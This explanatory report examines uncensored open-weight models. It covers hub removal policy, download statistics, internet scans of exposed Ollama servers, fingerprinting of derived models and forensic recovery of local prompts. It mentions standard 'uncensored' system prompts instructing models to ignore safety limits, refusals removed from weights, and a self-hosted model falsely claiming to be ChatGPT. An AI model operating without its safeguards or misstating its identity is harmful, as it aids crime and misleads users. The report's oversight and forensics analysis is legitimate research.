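The case for removing uncensored models from hubs is mostly that it would make them less convenient to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but he told Stokel-Walker that offering ready-made versions to everyone is different. Applications built on uncensored models have grown, seemingly in part because installation became easier, which supports his point. A hub could also affect many downloads by acting against only a few accounts, because the top 20 received nearly 86% of the downloads counted in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*.

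Weidmann's main objection is that removal would leave only powerful people with unrestricted models. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* makes a milder version of this argument, that open development spreads power but gives less control over risk. Nvidia's purchase strengthens Weidmann's point, because one of the world's largest technology companies would now decide whether to ban these models from the main hub. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made a related complaint in July, accusing the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

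A blanket ban would also get in the way of useful work. After its hosted model refused to help, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an ordinary open-weight model, to investigate its July break-in. But security teams will sometimes need a model that doesn't refuse at all. A ban would hinder researchers too, since they could count and test uncensored models only because people had published them openly.

Civitai's experience suggests that removing models can be worthwhile even if some people move elsewhere. Those who moved had to organise an archive and disguise the files, and most of the deleted models hadn't reappeared on Hugging Face when 404 Media looked. Uncensored text models may be harder to suppress, since anyone with the original weights can make a new one in minutes. A narrower policy seems easier to defend, in which Hugging Face would consistently remove models that people advertise for crimes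 and ban uploaders who keep posting them. This would barely affect legitimate researchers. Uploaders could describe their models more blandly, but then fewer people looking for a hacking tool would find one.

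## What can anyone observe of a model running on someone else's machine?

Hubs, cloud companies and police rarely see anyone's conversation with a downloaded model, because the prompts and answers exist on the machine that runs the model and on the device the user types into. Everyone else has to rely on traces such as downloads, payments or network traffic. How much these reveal depends mostly on where the machine is and who controls it.

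### Four places to run the same model

Suppose four people run the same open-weight model. One uses an offline laptop, another uses servers in their employer's building, a third rents a machine from a cloud company, and a fourth leaves a server open to anyone on the internet.

| Observer | Offline laptop | Company's own servers | Rented cloud machine | Server open to the internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
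| Model's developer | At most the download | At most the download | At most the download | What any stranger can see, including answers to test questions |
| Cloud company | Nothing | Nothing | Customer, payments, hours, power and amount of traffic, but not normally prompts | The same, if the server is a rented one |
| Network operator | The download's size and source, then nothing | Connections to the outside, but no internal traffic | Times and amounts, but not encrypted content | Who connects and when, and the content too if nobody has encrypted it |
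| Employer | Whatever it records on a work laptop, and nothing on a private one | Everything it decides to log | Usage and bills, if it owns the account, plus any logs it keeps | The same as on its other servers, if it owns this one and knows about it |
| Police | What is left on the disk, after seizing it | The company's logs, with a legal order | The cloud company's records, with a legal order | The open service, then records that may identify its owner |

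Most downloads are encrypted, so an internet provider can see that a customer received 8 gigabytes from Hugging Face but not which model it was. Model file sizes are public, which narrows the possibilities, but many models are similar in size. If the customer then runs the model offline on a laptop, it produces no network traffic.

Electricity use reveals even less at home. A laptop running a model draws roughly as much power as one running a demanding video game. A landlord or electricity company might notice a server with eight high-end AI chips, which can draw around 10 kilowatts, but could not tell from the meter whether it was being used to write ransomware or translate novels.

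A cloud company has its customer's payment details and can measure how busy each chip is. Some services encrypt a rented machine's memory, so the company couldn't read the prompts there even if it were willing to.

### What a download count measures

A developer can count downloads from its own page on a model hub, but that count isn't the number of people who downloaded the model. According to the October 2024 version of Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for certain files, usually a small configuration file that comes with the weights. It also counts requests for information about the file, even if the file itself isn't fetched. A program that checks for a new version whenever it starts could therefore add to the total long after its user downloaded the model. Someone who copies a whole set of compressed versions can add one download for each file.

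According to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, developers on a paid plan can see daily download totals for each of their models, including repeat downloads by the same user. Hugging Face also sells some customers a log of individual requests, which gives the time, the country, the region or city, and the software that made the request. The log replaces the user's account name, or their internet address if they haven't logged in, with a code that the developer can't reverse.

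These codes let a developer estimate how many different people downloaded a model, but the estimate can be too low or too high. Students who share a university's internet address may be counted as one person, while someone who downloads the model at home and again at work may be counted as two. The totals can also change later. In a Hugging Face forum post, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a user who checked "all time" counts every day reported that some fell.

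The biggest omission from a developer's download count is downloads made away from the developer's own page. If Priya, in the earlier example, alters a model and reposts it, downloads of her version appear in her statistics, not the developer's. Hugging Face's figures also miss copies that people get elsewhere, as did the earlier counts of uncensored models. Even a perfect download count wouldn't measure use, because one person may try a model once and delete it while another runs it all day for a year.

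### Scanning the internet for open servers

Researchers can observe some self-hosted models directly by looking for machines whose owners have left them open. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, did this for Ollama servers. Over 293 days, they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 computers in 130 countries that responded as Ollama servers.

Most of the hosts appeared only intermittently. About 36% appeared only once. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, accounted for nearly 76% of all observations. So 175,108 machines were open at some point, but far fewer would have been open on any one day.

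Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that a one-day scan in September 2025 found 21,100 Ollama hosts. More than half were on an Amazon network, and over 70% of the hosts there offered at least 49 services. Ordinary servers seldom offer so many, so Censys suspected that many were honeypots, decoys that security companies set up to attract attackers. When Censys excluded hosts with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. The joint study's published account doesn't mention a similar filter, so its total may include decoys.

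Censys also sent each of the 10,600 hosts two harmless questions, and about 1,500 responded to at least one. About 87% of the running models took up 10 gigabytes or less, and about 0.35% took up more than 100 gigabytes. A model like GLM-5.3 needs several hundred gigabytes, so the exposed machines are a poor guide to how people use the most capable open-weight models.

In the longer study, over 48% of hosts advertised tool use, meaning the model could run code or operate other software. This figure shows how the hosts were configured, but not what they had done. Tool use makes an open server more dangerous because a stranger could use the server to reach the owner's files or other systems, as well as to generate text.

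Finding a server doesn't identify its owner. SentinelLABS used two methods to classify the network behind each host, and couldn't classify 16% of hosts with one and 19% with the other. Even a successful classification may give only the name of an internet provider with millions of customers. The owner may also have nothing to do with a harmful request, since strangers can use an open server without permission. An investigator who traces a phishing email to such a server may therefore still not know who used it to write the email.

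The researchers also looked for signs that owners had removed safeguards. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, had a standard "uncensored" system prompt, meaning that the model receives instructions before each conversation to ignore its safety limits. The true number could be higher, because the researchers could read system prompts only where the server included them in its replies, and they counted only standard wordings. They could also easily have missed servers running models whose refusals had been removed from their weights, since those models don't need such a prompt.

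The scan also misses the machines that matter most for judging private use. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so these machines don't reply to a scanner, and the scan can't show how many there are. Nobody can estimate that number from the count of public servers either, because people who open their servers to the internet, by mistake or on purpose, may differ from those who don't.

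### Recognising a model from its answers

A developer who suspects that a public service runs the developer's model can't settle the question by asking the model what it is, because the answer may be false. Censys received a reply from one of the exposed Ollama servers that identified the model as ChatGPT, based on GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI had never published.

A model fingerprint is better evidence. Some fingerprints are quirks that a developer finds by testing its own model, and others are responses that it adds through extra training before release. In either case, the developer keeps a secret list of questions and expected answers. It sends the questions to the suspected service like any other customer and counts the matches.

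Suppose there are 20 questions, and an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one by accident, independently of the others. The chance of *k* matches is:

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20−k)

C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 20. An unrelated model has about an 18% chance of at least one match, so a single match is weak evidence. The chance of two or more is about 1.7%. The chance of five or more, found by adding the probabilities for *k* = 5 to 20, is about 1.4 in a million. A developer who checked 1,000 unrelated services and required at least five matches would have about a 0.14% chance of wrongly accusing any of them.

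The result depends on the 1% figure, which can be far too low. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) also used 20 questions per model. They took multiple-choice questions and searched for extra text that would make the original model pick an answer it would normally be unlikely to pick. They then checked whether other models picked the same answer. With only four options, unrelated models often did.

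| Original model | Average matches, models derived from it | Average matches, unrelated models | Chance of 5 or more matches out of 20 at the unrelated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 68% | 10% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 67% | 31% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 29% | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 16% | 20% |

The last column uses the same formula as before, with the measured averages in place of 1%. Five matches would be almost worthless as evidence for two of these models. For Qwen3-1.7B Instruct, a developer could require 11 matches, which an unrelated model with a 10% match rate would reach less than once in a million tests. Models derived from Qwen3-1.7B Instruct average about 14. But for Llama 3, derived models average about 9 matches and unrelated ones about 6, so a test of 20 questions can't come close to that level of certainty.

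Wu and colleagues also tried their questions through the commercial service OpenRouter. Llama 3 8B Instruct matched 29% of its own fingerprint there, while three unrelated models matched between 0% and 12%. The right model still scored highest, but a strict threshold would have missed it. A developer has to test unrelated models first and set the threshold from those results.

### Do fingerprints survive fine-tuning?

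Fingerprints differ in how well they survive further training. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted six kinds of fingerprint in a model with 3 billion weights and then fine-tuned it separately on each of four ordinary collections of text. Two kinds were still detectable after every run. The other four kinds survived three, two, one and none of the runs.

The researchers developed one of the two most durable methods themselves. It trains the model to arrange the ideas at the end of a maths answer in one of several secret patterns. To check a service, the developer asks it 100 ordinary maths questions and looks for the patterns. A threshold of 22 detections keeps false alarms below one in 1,000. The patterns don't depend on exact wording, and in the researchers' tests the fingerprint survived when they reworded the questions and when they translated the answers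 into another language and back. But the models they tested had at most about 7 billion weights, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to models a hundred times larger.

Compression can also erase a fingerprint. Two of the six kinds of fingerprint failed when Sun and colleagues stored the 3-billion-weight model's weights in 4 bits each, similar to the format most exposed Ollama machines use. All six survived the same compression in a larger model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports better results, with most models keeping their planted fingerprints after compression and after fine-tuning on two datasets. Differences in the fingerprints, models and training data could all explain this, so a developer can't assume that fingerprints generally survive fine-tuning.

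Planting a fingerprint in advance may not be necessary. In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran an existing test that compares only the models' ordinary answers. The test recognised 146 of 160 fine-tuned descendants and raised one false alarm in 2,400 comparisons between unrelated models.

Their own method works out which of two related models came first, which could matter when two companies accuse each other of copying. It needs the weights of both models and of a third from the same family, so it suits files on a hub or a seized disk. Fine-tuning two copies of a parent on different material usually changes their weights in unrelated directions, so measured from the parent, the cosine of the angle between the two changes is close to 0. Measured from one of the children, the cosine of the angle between the directions to the parent and to the other child is higher. It is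 1/√2, or about 0.71, if the two changes are equally large and at right angles. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent, and this rule was correct in 95.3% of the comparisons.

Tests that rely on a model's answers work less well against a service that tries to defeat them. *Stemma* (2026) proposes another such test, but assumes that the service doesn't detect the questions or alter its replies to them. A business that has forgotten to credit the developer will probably meet that assumption, but one selling a model for use in crime may not.

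A convincing fingerprint match shows that a service runs a developer's model or a descendant of it, but not what customers ask, whether anyone has been harmed or whether the service has permission. The developer also needs a way to send the model questions, which it doesn't have when the model runs on a private laptop. Fingerprints are therefore most useful for disputes with businesses and for checking what a seller supplies. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), for instance, describes using them to check whether unofficial resellers were providing the models they advertised.

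### How Cursor's use of Kimi came to light

Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 but didn't mention Kimi when it launched the model in March 2026. VentureBeat reports that within hours a developer called Fynn had passed the traffic from Cursor's program through software on their own computer that let them read it. One request contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl", so Fynn didn't need a fingerprint to identify the base model.

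Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have disclosed it. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, seems to have been surprised. According to *What Cursor Didn't Say About Composer 2*, a personal blog post, Moonshot's head of pretraining, Yulun Du, then compared the two models' tokenizers, which split text into tokens, and found them identical. He publicly asked why Cursor wasn't respecting the licence. An identical tokenizer is weaker evidence than the name, since any company can copy a published one.

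Moonshot later said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. Du was right about the model but apparently hadn't known that Cursor had permission. The case also shows that a developer may learn little even when a prominent company is using its model legally through a commercial host.

A fingerprint might not have worked here, because Cursor retrained Kimi K2.5 far more than researchers retrained the fingerprinted models in the academic tests. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which does name Kimi K2.5 as the base, describes extensive further training on code followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from scores. A Cursor executive said only about a quarter of the total computing power went into the Kimi base. The leak was also partly luck, because Cursor had blocked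 this kind of inspection on its previous model and soon blocked it again.

### What an organisation can log

An organisation that runs its own model can see more than anybody else. If it makes all staff use one server, it can record who sent each request and when, which version of the model answered, the full text of the exchange, and any commands the model ran. It can then look for patterns across an account, as the provider of a hosted model does. Neither the model's developer nor the cloud company gets these records unless the organisation shares them.

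*Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (Murtuza, 2026) recommends that the makers of programs like Ollama offer businesses an optional, standard log of users, prompts and answers. Such logs help only if people can trust them, so each entry could include a hash of the previous one. Anyone who changed an entry would have to recalculate every hash after it, and a copy of the latest hash kept elsewhere would expose the change.

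A complete log creates risks. A hospital that records every prompt has made another copy of its patients' information, and an intruder who steals the log gets all of it. Staff may also stop asking honest questions if they think a manager will read them. A sensible compromise might be to keep the names and times for longer than the text, and to let only a few people read the text, and only for a specific reason. Deleting the text sooner would make it harder to investigate misuse that nobody noticed until months later.

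Even thorough logging on the official server misses models that employees run themselves. Download records may help a little. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, an administrator of an organisation's account can see how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did, but not the names of the files. A sudden 300-gigabyte increase would be worth asking about, but a small uncensored model could easily go unnoticed among a programmer's ordinary downloads. Downloads made through a personal account wouldn't appear at all.

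### What investigators can recover from a computer

A model run offline can't be observed over the network, but someone who later examines the disk may find traces of it. Murtuza installed three popular programs on clean Windows and Linux systems, sent each the same ten prompts, and compared the disks before and after.

| Program | What the test recovered from disk |
|---|---|
| LM Studio | Every prompt and answer, with times, settings and the name of the model |
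| Ollama | Every prompt typed on the command line, but no answers in that file and no prompts from other apps |
| llama.cpp | Prompts included in the command that started the program, but none typed in its interactive mode |

Ollama keeps a list of a downloaded model's parts with their hashes, so an investigator who examines the computer can establish exactly which model was on it. LM Studio may keep text from documents that the user gave to the model, even after the user deletes the originals. If the police seize a computer while it is running, its memory may contain prompts that the program never saved.

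These results came from a controlled test in which the investigator had full access and the user had made no serious attempt to hide anything. They show what these versions of the programs store, but they don't measure how often police succeed in real cases. Finding an uncensored model on a disk also doesn't prove that its owner used it to commit a crime. A saved prompt asking for a particular phishing email, timestamped shortly before that email was sent, would be much stronger evidence, though investigators would still have to show who typed it.

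Prompts recovered from an open server can be harder to attribute than those from a private laptop, because strangers may have sent them. Some programs record the internet address each request came from, which could help separate the owner's activity from everyone else's.

Police normally need a warrant for a search like this, and Murtuza argues that the warrant should be specific. People ask a private model about their health, money and relationships, so a complete history can reveal more than a diary. Officers looking for evidence of fraud could end up reading all of it.

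### Reporting by cloud companies and chips

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Verified names would help police find out who rented a machine used in an attack. But the reporting requirement was aimed at training new models, and running or altering an existing one takes far less computing power.

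Training a leading model takes millions of chip-hours, but O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models in about 34, and removing a model's refusals can take minutes. A reporting threshold low enough to catch either kind of change would also catch a huge number of students and ordinary businesses, and it would be hard to tell from the reports which of them meant harm.

Other proposals would put the reporting in the chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require a way to check the location of advanced AI chips after export. Because the check would cover only location, it could help enforce export controls without anyone reading a prompt, but it wouldn't reveal whether a chip in a permitted country was running an uncensored model.

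Chips could in principle also report how heavily they were being used or compare the weights they load with a list of known models. Comparing file hashes would miss nearly every altered model, while a more flexible test would sometimes flag models it shouldn't. To tell a security test from a real attack, the system would need the prompts and the surrounding facts, and even providers who have the prompts often can't tell.

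Reading the prompts would remove much of the reason to run a model privately. Hospitals and law firms would again be sending confidential material, or at least reports about it, to someone outside. A government could use the same system to find journalists or dissidents, and anyone who broke into it could observe computers around the world. Even reporting only the model's name would create a register of what people run at home. A reporting system would also take years to have much effect, because the computers people already own don't have one and can run most of the models found in the Ollama scans.
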